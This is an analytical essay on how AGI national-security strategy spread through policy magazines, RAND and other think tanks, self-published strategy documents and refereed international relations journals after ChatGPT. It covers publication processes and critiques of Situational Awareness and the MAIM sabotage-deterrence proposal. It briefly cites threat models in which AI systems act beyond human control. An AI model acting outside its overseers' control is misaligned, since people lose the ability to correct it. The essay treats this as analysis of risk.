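# AGI strategy after ChatGPT: policy magazines, think tanks and refereed international relations journals

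## AGI, the discipline of international relations, and the order in which texts appeared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. The idea is decades old, but it seldom featured in writing on war and diplomacy until OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next four years, a series of essays and reports argued that AGI is a national security problem because the first state to build it might dominate the others, or the fear of this might start a war. The best-known appeared in the magazine Foreign Affairs, from the RAND Corporation and other think tanks, or on their authors' own websites. International relations (IR), the academic discipline that studies war and rivalry between states, has its own journals, which ask outside scholars to judge a submission before accepting it. Why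 did these writers publish elsewhere, what did that allow them to do, and how far have the journals since taken up the argument?

### AGI, superintelligence and narrow AI

Authors define AGI differently, which matters when the subject is power. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes it as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) set a much higher bar in *The AI Power Paradox*, the point at which AI exceeds human performance at any given task.

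RAND and Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. The editors let each contributor choose a definition of AGI, and most definitions combined performance at or above human level on valuable tasks, a general scope, and a degree of autonomy. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, found definitions "all over the map" and took the excitement about AGI as grounds for suspicion. AGI might also arrive without anyone noticing. The staff of RAND's AGI initiative, in their newsletter *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, describe the threshold as "unknown, potentially unknowable", and Stokes allows that it may be neither discrete nor observable. That would be a problem for any strategy that requires a government to know when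 its rival has crossed the threshold.

Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a definition close to the one in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal sets a stricter test, superiority in all fields, and thinks AI could meet it in three to five years if models keep improving predictably with size, data and computing power. AGI and superintelligence tend to be confused because many authors expect the first to lead quickly to the second, since systems that can do the work of AI researchers could speed up the design of their successors. An argument that starts with AGI may therefore end up depending on what a superintelligence could do.

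Narrow AI is AI built for a limited domain, such as target recognition or decision support. People who study security were writing about it before ChatGPT. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (October 2022) concerns AI-enabled weapons. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre 2023), published in the Texas National Security Review, a security journal, is about whether states could agree to restrain such weapons. An article like this is not evidence that journals have taken up AGI, even though its title includes "artificial intelligence". But the line between narrow and general AI is getting harder to draw. OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues 2026) covers only systems capable of broad cognitive labor and leaves out image recognition and late-phase targeting. Yet general systems, according to the paper, are taking over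 specialized functions.

### Why a state might treat AGI as a security matter

Much of the worry concerns the speed of military research. Pruet and colleagues ask the reader to suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have made a century of ordinary progress, before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. Sensing would then be fifty years ahead of what one would otherwise expect at the end of that submarine's service. Missile submarines deter because an enemy cannot find them, so a state that learned to find them would weaken its rival's nuclear force without building any new warheads. The tenfold rate is an assumption, and faster research might help the engineers who hide submarines as much as the navies that hunt them. But military planners and procurement offices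 have no experience of change at that pace, whichever side it favored.

Mitre described five dangers of AGI: a decisive "wonder weapon", a broad shift in the sources of national power, nonexperts with access to weapons knowledge, AI systems that act beyond human control, and instability during the race itself. To give the senators a sense of scale, Mitre asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

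The last of the five dangers does not require AGI to exist. Leaders who believe that a rival is close to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else, may consider a preventive attack to stop it from becoming stronger. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that such beliefs can influence governments whether or not they are true. Billy Perrigo's TIME article *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris in which twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played governments racing for AGI. After an hour, the American team had decided to block all chip exports to China, and the moderator had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Such a game shows how players reason under its designers' rules, so it is a poor guide to how likely these events are.

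Others doubt the premise. Stokes argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which might sometimes be unworkable. James Fearon, writing alongside Mueller, does not expect AGI to free any state from the danger of nuclear retaliation.

### International relations and the outlets around it

International relations (IR) scholars study relations among states, including why governments arm, when threats deter, and why rivals fight wars that leave both worse off. Writers on AGI often borrow from them. Hendrycks and colleagues begin from the premise of realism, one of the discipline's main schools, that states have no central authority above them and each relies on its own strength for safety. Their proposed deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, takes its name and much of its logic from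 nuclear strategy. Mitre cites a book by the IR scholar Michael Horowitz for the claim that adopting a new military technology matters more than inventing it. Given this borrowing, one might have expected IR journals to take up the debate early.

A refereed journal, such as International Security or International Organization, sends submissions to outside scholars, usually anonymously, before its editors decide. At a policy magazine, the editors decide what to publish without this outside review. Foreign Affairs, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, still prints its founding editor's 1922 statement that the magazine is responsible not for contributors' views but only for "giving them a chance to appear there" (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). A think tank employs or commissions its reports' authors and runs its own quality check, sometimes with outside reviewers. A self-published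 strategy document goes online when its authors think it is ready.

Foreign Affairs was early to publish on AI, though less so on AGI. In *The AI Power Paradox*, Ian Bremmer, who runs a political risk consultancy, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote about governance and the power of technology companies, and discussed AGI in one passage as a speculative, more distant danger. Two months later, in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) urged Presidents Biden and Xi to talk directly. They wrote of "superhuman capabilities" and warned that machines might begin to set their own objectives within five years, but did not use the term AGI. In July 2025, Colin Kahl and Mitre wrote in the magazine about US-China competition. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) wrote there, in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, about how to plan when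 nobody knows which course AI will take; Jake Sullivan had been Biden's national security adviser.

The long self-published texts center on AGI or superintelligence. Aschenbrenner posted *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, in June 2024. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) described him as a former member of an OpenAI safety team who had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* followed in March 2025 on a preprint server, which hosts papers before or without peer review. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario of the coming years, on their own website. The scenario drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants.

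RAND's work on the subject includes the February 2025 paper by Mitre and Joel Predd from which Mitre's testimony came. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) reported on exercises in which participants handled an imagined AGI crisis. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) proposed reducing the danger of war by making the AI industry more resilient. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) grew out of a June 2025 roundtable of academic, industry and government experts.

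OpenAI published its own analysis, the paper by Pruet and colleagues, in February 2026. The four authors interviewed senior national security figures, including Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general. None of the interviewees felt confident predicting what was coming. Danzig thought the effect on armed forces would depend mostly on how well they absorbed the technology. The paper lists technical questions whose answers would help policymakers, and avoids forecasting dates. The questions cover deterrence and the use of force, the resources behind national power, and a state's ability to understand its competitive environment. One is whether computing capacity will become a decisive national resource.

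They also argue that progress depends on better information from the AI laboratories, as deterrence theory once depended on technical input from nuclear scientists. This is reasonable, since a laboratory knows things about its models that outsiders do not, but it is also a convenient argument for a laboratory to make, and OpenAI made the decision to publish. To show the range of opinion on AI and security, the paper names six widely cited works: two RAND studies, Yuval Noah Harari's popular book *Nexus*, *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027* and *Superintelligence Strategy*. None is an article in a refereed IR journal. Four people at one company chose these works, so the list is weak evidence about the field as a whole, but it gives some idea of what counted as the literature inside a leading laboratory more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

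### Fifteen texts in order of date

| Date | Authors | Text | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2023 | Bremmer and Suleyman | *The AI Power Paradox* | Foreign Affairs |
| 13 October 2023 | Kissinger and Allison | *The Path to AI Arms Control* | Foreign Affairs |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | *Situational Awareness* | Author's website |
| February 2025 | Mitre and Predd | *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* | RAND |
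| March 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Preprint server |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | *AI 2027* | Authors' website |
| 9 July 2025 | Kahl and Mitre | *The Real AI Race* | Foreign Affairs |
| 24 September 2025 | Kreps and colleagues | *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* | RAND and Perry World House |
| 14 October 2025 | Predd and colleagues | *Infinite Potential* | RAND |
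| 24 November 2025 | Lindsay | *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* | Perry World House |
| January 2026 | Federation of American Scientists | *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* | Federation of American Scientists |
| 27 January 2026 | Sullivan and Feldman | *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* | Foreign Affairs |
| 6 February 2026 | Pruet and colleagues | *AI and International Security* | OpenAI |
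| 27 April 2026 | Frelinger and Mueller | *The AGI Rideout Strategy* | RAND |
| 27 August 2026 | Stokes, for CNAS | *Superpowers and AGI* | CNAS |

These dates show only the order in which readers could find the texts. An earlier text did not necessarily lead to a later one, since two authors may have been reacting to the same new model or to the same conversations in Washington and San Francisco.

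Writing on AGI strategy began before ChatGPT. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) examined how a single project might gain a decisive strategic advantage. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of teams that race to build AI and skimp on safety, in the interdisciplinary journal AI & Society. A reply to *Situational Awareness*, titled *The AI guys meet national security*, dismissed much of it as a restatement of the "technological singularity", an old idea about runaway technical progress.

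The link between AI and great-power rivalry also predates ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *The US and China Are Gearing Up for an AI Cold War* reported on an earlier book, co-written by Henry Kissinger, that treated AI as a contest between the United States and China and a matter of the balance of power. Ignatius's *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger* quoted Kissinger's warning about "a mad race for some catastrophe", which he gave at Washington National Cathedral on 16 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT's release.

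A new wave of writing on very advanced AI, aimed at people who make or study security policy, began after that date. If any essay on advanced AI and great-power rivalry counts, the two earliest entries in the table are from Foreign Affairs. If AGI or superintelligence has to be the main subject, the earliest is *Situational Awareness*, which Aschenbrenner self-published online some eight months before RAND released the paper by Mitre and Predd.

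## How magazines, think tanks and journals decide what to publish

A scholar with an idea for a paper on AGI and war in the spring of 2023 could have pitched it to Foreign Affairs, written it at a think tank such as RAND, sent it to a refereed journal, or posted it online the day she finished. Her choice would have determined who could block the paper, for what reasons, and how much readers would learn about how it came to be published.

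### A Foreign Affairs essay

Foreign Affairs takes pitches and full manuscripts from anyone and considers them on a rolling basis. Submissions include a note on the author's current and past positions, recent publications and relevant experience. The magazine wants English that professionals and general readers can both read "with ease and pleasure", and it tries to avoid footnotes. Magazines also commission essays from people whose views their editors want, but the Foreign Affairs guidelines cover only unsolicited work.

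The editors can turn a piece down for any reason, since the guidelines list no grounds for rejection and promise no outside referee's report. The magazine tells prospective authors, "We do not have fact checkers", and relies on writers for the accuracy of their work. Writers should be able to produce a citation for any fact or quotation if asked, though the printed essay will seldom include it. They must also affirm that no AI tool generated any of the text.

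Readers of *The AI Power Paradox* in August 2023 knew who had written it and that the editors of Foreign Affairs thought it worth printing. They could not tell whether the editors had shown the technical passages to a specialist. The author's identity also counts for more at Foreign Affairs than at a journal that hides it from reviewers. One argument for this is that part of the interest of an essay on AI by Henry Kissinger lay in learning what a former secretary of state thought, whatever the quality of the argument. The risk is that editors print a weak argument because its author is famous.

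Foreign Affairs was once closer to an academic journal. In *Scholarly Research & Policy Relevance*, Sean Lynn-Jones, who spent most of three decades as an editor of the refereed journal International Security, recalls that some Foreign Affairs articles several decades ago were longer, more scholarly and footnoted. He groups Foreign Affairs with Foreign Policy and Survival, which publish on security policy without academic peer review.

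### A RAND publication

RAND publishes commentary only by its own researchers, according to its *Press Room*. Outside academics, such as Sarah Kreps and James Fearon, needed a commission to publish a paper there.

RAND can begin reviewing its own staff's research before anything is written. Its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) come with guidance on applying them at the start of a project, while it is under way, and when the team has a finished product. Researchers must seek out a range of perspectives and report their assumptions, limitations and sources of support. RAND's *Research Integrity* describes rules against conflicts of interest, which include project screening and mandatory disclosure. Checking a study at the start is an advantage, because a journal's referees usually see it too late to change the design. But RAND employs the researchers,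 owns the series and decides whether to publish the work.

At RAND, the amount of review a reader can count on depends on the series. The web page for *Infinite Potential*, by Predd and colleagues, lists it as one of RAND's Research Reports, all of which "undergo rigorous peer review". The AGI Rideout paper by Frelinger and Mueller is an Expert Insights paper. RAND describes that series only as offering "perspectives on timely policy issues", without mentioning peer review. RAND's general promise of quality assurance also covers Expert Insights papers, so they may still be reviewed, but that promise is less specific than the one for Research Reports.

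In a second report from the same series of exercises, about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) thank two peer reviewers, Mike Decker and Emily Yoder, and call them "our colleagues". RAND describes review by experts "inside and outside of RAND" in a recruitment text, and other reports may well have had outside readers, but this report's acknowledgments name only colleagues as reviewers. The two are not independent of the publisher, though colleagues can be severe critics, and these two may know more about crisis exercises than most professors of international relations.

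The commissioned volume by Kreps and colleagues is an Expert Insights publication. The editors checked the papers for spelling and edited them lightly, but otherwise presented them "as submitted". They thank five people for helping develop the volume but do not call any of them reviewers. Kreps's argument there that a faster race to AGI might be more stable is therefore the view of an expert whom the editors chose, much as it would be in a magazine.

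RAND does not consistently reserve its Research Report label for its more technical work. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) sets out a series of game-theoretic models of the United States and China, with mathematical statements and payoffs. It too came out as an Expert Insights paper, although it is the kind of paper in which a referee might catch an error in a proof.

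RAND also presents its arguments in formats with even weaker guarantees. Mitre included a note in his Senate testimony that it "is not a research publication". RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* publishes its newsletter on Substack. All of these carry the RAND name, and a busy reader could easily miss the differences.

### A refereed journal

International Security, which Harvard's Belfer Center edits, is the refereed journal most open to policy arguments. Lynn-Jones cites a survey that found it published more articles with explicit policy recommendations than any other security studies journal. Under its *Submission Guidelines*, manuscripts should be 8,000 to 15,000 words long, including footnotes, with the author's name removed.

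One or more editors read the manuscript first and can reject it without outside review if they think it unsuitable, which is called a desk rejection. Otherwise they send it to two or three outside reviewers of their choosing. The reviewers and the author do not learn each other's identities. Manuscripts with positive reports go to all five editors, who pick the best of that group for the next issue. The editors may also ask for a revision without promising to publish it, and they reject several revised manuscripts every year. A paper is unlikely to be published without the reviewers' support, but the editors make the final decision.

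International Security gives more specific grounds for rejection than a magazine does. It does not want short, undocumented papers that are mainly "opinion and advocacy", and it rarely accepts highly technical ones. It prefers articles that current events are unlikely to overtake and that people will still read in a decade. As at Foreign Affairs, the author is responsible for the facts, because the journal lacks the staff to check every number and quotation, but its footnotes let readers check them.

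A published article may thank its anonymous reviewers, but the journal asks authors not to mention how many there were, and the reviewers' reports stay private. Readers know that outsiders approved of the article, but not who they were or what they objected to. At RAND, reviewers may instead be named and come from inside the organization.

At some journals, most manuscripts never reach a referee. The Central European Journal of International and Security Studies (CEJISS), a smaller journal that publishes unusually full figures, rejected 84 percent of submissions in 2024 without sending them out for review, according to its *Citation metrics*. It published three quarters of the manuscripts it did send out. Its *Annual report 2025* gives a similar acceptance rate after review, 77 percent. CEJISS's editors therefore do most of the selecting themselves, as they would at a magazine.

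The same may be true of larger journals. Security Studies' *About this journal*, with figures from about 2023, gives a median of nine days to a first decision for all submissions, but 75 days for those sent to referees. This suggests the editors decided at least half of the submissions without referees. At least two anonymous referees review each article the journal publishes, and it accepts 11 percent of submissions.

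Authors whose papers are not rejected at first can expect to revise them. Manuscripts accepted by the American Political Science Review, a general political science journal, had gone through 2.95 revisions on average, according to its *Editorial Report Executive Summary Fall 2022* (2022). Its editors accepted 5.9 percent of submissions overall, but 74 percent of those that received an invitation to revise after the first round. The *Activity Report* for 2025 from the Turkish journal International Relations lists the stages of its process: two readings by managing editors, one by associate editors, two rounds of anonymous review, the author's revisions, and a final reading by the editorial board. The 24 articles the journal published that year had taken 360 days on average.

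| Journal and period | Acceptance rate | Time to first decision | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Studies, about 2023 | 11% | 9 days (75 if reviewed) | 98 days from acceptance to online |
| CEJISS, 2024 | 9% | 6 days | 8.8 months from submission to online |
| CEJISS, 2025 | not given | 9 days | 8 months from submission to online |
| International Relations, 2025 | not given | 23 days | 360 days from submission |

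These figures are not strictly comparable because Security Studies reports medians and the other two report averages. Times to publication also leave out papers that a journal did not publish, including those that spent four months there before going to another journal.

### Publishing it oneself

Someone who posts a strategy document on a website needs approval only from any co-authors, though an employer or a lawyer may object to particular passages. *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared on a preprint server, where moderators can reject a paper as unscholarly or off topic.

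Authors who publish their own work can ask anyone for criticism and can ignore it. Forty specialists who read a self-published draft may criticize it more rigorously than two journal referees would. But the authors choose these readers and decide what to say about them afterward, so they can publish without disclosing that a critic thought the central claim was wrong.

A company that publishes its own research, as OpenAI did with *AI and International Security*, is in between. Its management can stop a paper, and might do so for commercial reasons unrelated to its argument.

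### An article begun when GPT-4 appeared

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind the original ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. Suppose our scholar began an article that day and submitted it three months later, on 14 June, which is fast for 10,000 words with footnotes.

International Security ordinarily takes up to three or four months to decide on a manuscript, and another five or six to edit and publish it. The journal gives eight months as the normal minimum and says that a manuscript submitted in March would not ordinarily appear before the winter issue. On that schedule, one submitted in June 2023 would appear in the spring 2024 issue at the earliest. If the editors asked for a revision, and the author and the second round of review each took about three months, publication would be delayed until the fall of 2024 or the following winter.

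At Security Studies' median times, a 75-day review would end on 28 August 2023, and the article would be online by 4 December if the editors accepted it without changes. Few articles are accepted without revision. Three months of revision and a second 75-day review would delay online publication to 19 May 2024. The figures for the other two journals come from 2024 and 2025, so they give only a rough estimate for 2023.

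| Journal and assumption | Publication | Notable models released since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Security Studies, no revision | 4 December 2023, online | Claude 2 |
| CEJISS, 2024 average | about 9 March 2024, online | Claude 2, Gemini, Claude 3 |
| International Security, no resubmission | Spring 2024 issue | Claude 2, Gemini, Claude 3 |
| Security Studies, one revision | 19 May 2024, online | The same, and GPT-4o |
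| International Relations, 2025 average | 8 June 2024 | The same, and GPT-4o |
| International Security, one resubmission | Fall 2024 or winter 2024–25 issue | The same, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview |

The last model, OpenAI's o1-preview, matters most for an argument about AGI. Released in September 2024, it was trained to reason at length before answering, and it did far better than GPT-4 on hard problems in mathematics and programming. An article that judged the prospects for AGI by GPT-4's abilities would have been out of date by the time it was published, while one about how rivals behave when each fears the other is about to pull ahead would have dated much less.

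By comparison, Foreign Affairs published Bremmer and Suleyman five months after GPT-4's release, and Kissinger and Allison seven months after. Our scholar would only just have submitted her article in June 2023, and would still have been waiting for the referees in August. The comparison is not quite fair, because outsiders don't know when Foreign Affairs' contributors started writing, and these contributors may have had much of their argument ready before March.

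RAND was only modestly faster than the quickest journal. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), an Expert Insights paper that tested several scenarios on technologists, policymakers and scholars, came out on 3 November 2023, one month before the earliest date in the table. If Security Studies had asked for a revision, the gap would have been more than six months.

### How journals shorten the wait

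Most journals now put an accepted article online before assigning it to a printed issue. This shortens the wait where a journal has a queue of accepted papers, but it doesn't shorten review. At CEJISS in 2024, the online version came out only about nine days before the printed one, and in 2025 both took eight months. International Security holds few articles over from one issue to another, so publishing online first would save little time there.

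Short formats take less time to write. The Journal of Global Security Studies' *Instructions to authors* offer forums and "research innovations" alongside full research articles, but both of these shorter formats still go through peer review. The journal also prints correspondence at its editors' discretion. International Security takes letters of up to 1,000 words and tries to publish them within a year of the article they answer. A letter must respond to something the journal has already printed, so nobody could have used one to introduce AGI to its readers.

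An author can also post a draft while it is under review, but International Security warns that earlier publication elsewhere will probably reduce a manuscript's chances, and decides such cases individually. It will consider a manuscript that is under review at another journal, because authors are under pressure to publish quickly. Foreign Affairs assumes that a submission is exclusive unless the author says otherwise.

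### Delay and selection

Peer review delays articles and also determines which ones are published. These two effects are easy to confuse when explaining why the AGI debate began outside refereed journals. Delay largely explains why the journals had little to offer in 2023, and perhaps through much of 2024, but it cannot explain an absence that lasts into late 2026. Even if writing took three months and publication took 360 days from submission, an author who started on the day GPT-4 was released could have completed the process three times by now.

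For the later period, selection is the more plausible explanation. Many of the AGI texts, as written, would not meet the journals' stated criteria. A Foreign Affairs essay is short and has no footnotes. *Situational Awareness* is far too long, and International Security would probably class much of it as advocacy. Security Studies tells authors that it is "not a policy journal" and wants articles that produce scholarly knowledge instead of arguing for a particular policy. Editors might also think that a paper that depends on trends in computing power belongs to another field. At International Relations, most desk rejections in 2025 were for papers outside the journal's area, though its editors find that area increasingly hard to define.

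But none of these rules excludes AGI. International Security has categories for theory and for the technological side of security, and its editors like articles that challenge conventional wisdom on important subjects. An author could assume that AGI exists, or is close, and reason about what states would then do. This would get around the lack of evidence about a machine nobody has built, and the article might stay relevant for the decade that the editors hope for. Referees could still object, sometimes rightly, that the assumption already contained the conclusion.

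Selection can also happen before an author submits anything. Someone who wants to change American policy this year has little reason to accept a one-in-ten chance of publication next year. According to Lynn-Jones, policymakers rarely if ever read a journal article and promptly adopt its recommendations. Such articles have more influence on students who later enter government, and they can help their authors get appointed to office. Influencing students is much too slow for an author who expects AGI within five years.

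Journals can only choose among the manuscripts they receive, and their overall acceptance rates do not show how many submissions were about AGI or how many of those were accepted. The rules also do not show why a particular author published elsewhere. Sarah Kreps was on the editorial board of Security Studies in September 2023, so she must have known how a refereed journal works. Two years later, RAND and Perry World House published her paper on the AGI race more or less as she had submitted it. She may have thought the paper too speculative or too urgent for a journal, or she may have accepted an invitation to write it.

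## Self-published strategy documents

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is rhetorical and far too long for a journal, but each step of its argument builds on the one before, and readers can test each step separately.

### From trend lines to an American lead

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner measures AI progress by tenfold increases in "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for how efficiently its algorithms use that power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power to train GPT-4 in 2023 as GPT-2 in 2019, and Aschenbrenner attributes a further gain of ten to a hundred times to better algorithms. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He expects a second jump of that size by the end of 2027, which could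 produce AGI, by which he means systems able to do an AI researcher's job.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of effective compute has more data behind it than any other part of his argument, but the data support his account of past growth better than they support the forecast. At his own trend rates, computing power and algorithms each contribute a factor of about three a year, so effective compute would grow about 10,000-fold in four years, but his headline figure is 100,000-fold. His best guess is that algorithms will supply a factor of 100, so computing power would have to supply a factor of 1,000, ten times what its long-run trend implies. That would take a training cluster costing more than $100 billion, which he calls plausible and knows of from rumor. A referee would probably have asked about the gap between the trend and the forecast. His comparison of AI models to high-schoolers and researchers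 is an analogy, as he admits, and the trend lines cannot show how large the step between the two is.

He also counts on "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as working through a problem step by step or using a computer. METR, an organization that evaluates models, found that such changes had raised the success rate of one base model, GPT-4, on a set of tasks from 5 percent to nearly 40 percent. Aschenbrenner finds these gains the hardest to quantify. He also says progress might stall because the laboratories were running out of internet text to train on.

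Leopold Aschenbrenner expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI can do AI research. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he estimates that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers. A leading laboratory had a few hundred when he wrote. The estimate assumes, among other things, that people think at about 100 tokens, or word fragments, a minute. He argues that with perhaps a million times more research effort, a decade of algorithmic progress would take a year.

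The number of researchers follows from Aschenbrenner's assumptions, but the tenfold speedup is a judgment. Automated researchers would have no more computing power for experiments than people do. Aschenbrenner thinks this is the most important bottleneck, but he finds it hard to believe that they could not use the same chips ten times better. He cites, among other evidence, colleagues at AI laboratories who told him that avoiding bugs and badly chosen experiments would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. He also prints a friend's objection: if more researchers would speed things up so much, why do the tens of thousands of academics in the field contribute so little to progress at the frontier? He dates a first version of the automated researcher to 2026 or 2027, the tenfold speedup to 2028, and superintelligence to the end of the decade.

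Aschenbrenner makes his security argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He holds that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours, and the war as a whole killed 292 people on the coalition side and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. If superintelligent researchers could do decades of military research in a few years, a small lead in AI would become a lead in weapons as large as the coalition's. He adds that a lead of "mere months" might be enough if takeoff is fast enough.

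Scholars disagree about what the Gulf War shows. Stephen Biddle argued in International Security in 1996 that advanced weapons produced such lopsided losses only because Iraqi troops were also poorly trained and made serious mistakes. Even on Aschenbrenner's reading, the war shows only the effect of a gap in weapons already in service, not that AI would open such a gap before a rival could respond, since armies have to build new weapons, test them and learn to use them.

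Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would probably let a state destroy its rival's nuclear forces first, by finding submarines with better sensors, sending in mouse-sized drones to sabotage launchers, and mass-producing interceptors. He doesn't estimate how many warheads would survive. In a later essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers much the same methods and thinks they would probably miss some of the arsenal, potentially leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation. Much of the rest of Aschenbrenner's case depends on a decisive military advantage, but here he only asserts that a state would have one.

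He has more evidence that China could compete. It was already able to make chips of the generation that Nvidia had used for its A100, and in a decade it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal the algorithms, he says, because security at American laboratories was so poor. He concludes that the United States needs a comfortable lead for safety as well as power. With a two-year lead, a country could stop for six months to make sure that it controlled its systems, but it would not dare to do so with a lead of only two months.

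*Situational Awareness* argues that a treaty would not solve the problem, for reasons close to those of IR scholars. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country could gain everything by cheating. *Situational Awareness* therefore proposes that the United States wait until it is clearly going to win, then offer China and others a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. The chapter *The Project* predicts that the US government will run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives two of the reasons, which are to keep secrets from China and to prevent private actors from becoming the most powerful in the world.

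A rival who accepted this argument would have strong reason to attack before the United States gained a decisive lead. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this in a footnote, where he expects "a big incentive" to disable enemy computing clusters. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made the point central to their reply, *The Manhattan Trap*, a preprint from the winter of 2024–25. They argue that if superintelligence would be decisive and governments know it, the assumptions that make racing attractive also make it likely to end in war or in losing control of the technology. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), also question whether the winner of a race could dominate the losers completely. Katzke and Futerman's reply is harder for Aschenbrenner to dismiss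 because it grants his assumption about military power. But each side would still need a way to check that the other was holding back, and Aschenbrenner doubts that any agreement could survive the temptation to cheat.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published in March 2025, builds its argument on a rival's incentive to attack. The Center for AI Safety announced it in *AI Safety Newsletter #49* in two lengths, a paper and an in-depth "expert version".

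They argue that rivals would sabotage a state's bid for dominance because their survival would be at risk whether or not that state kept control of its AI. Losing control would endanger everyone, while keeping it would let the state dominate everyone else, a position they compare to that of the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Other states would therefore act before the AI was ready. The argument is deduced from the realist view that states put survival first, and it works only if leaders believe in both dangers. Like Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison, the conquistador comparison illustrates an overwhelming advantage without showing that AI would confer one.

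Sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference in a rival's training runs. Cyberattacks on data centers might follow, and eventually physical attacks on the buildings or their power supply. Delaney adds killing leading researchers, firing conventional missiles and detonating a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across a continent, and thinks each step much less likely than the one before. The claim that such attacks are feasible rests partly on facts about the hardware. It costs billions of dollars, sits in buildings that are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and comes from a supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years.

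MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction relies on threats to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM each side threatens to strike the other's machines first, to stop it from completing an AI project. This can deter a rival only if a government can see roughly how far the rival has got, and if the rival believes the threat and has some idea of what would trigger it. To make deterrence more likely to work, the authors want states to discuss these thresholds, agree on a ladder of escalation, and eventually allow inspections. They also want states to avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that a rival might read as preparation for a breakout.

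### Six months of public argument

On 13 March 2025, about a week after the paper appeared, RAND published a commentary by three of its researchers, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, David Abecassis, and Jason Ross Arnold also wrote critiques. Hendrycks and Khoja answered all of them on 22 September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

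Several critics doubted that governments could reliably track their rivals' AI progress. Rehman and colleagues thought each side would find it so hard to tell when the other had reached the dangerous moment that both would watch with near-paranoia, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold warned that sudden jumps in capability would catch states off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these problems make conflict more likely, but say they come with any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that frightened governments may misjudge each other whatever strategists write. But bad intelligence does more harm to a strategy in which governments attack based on what they see than to one in which they protect their own systems.

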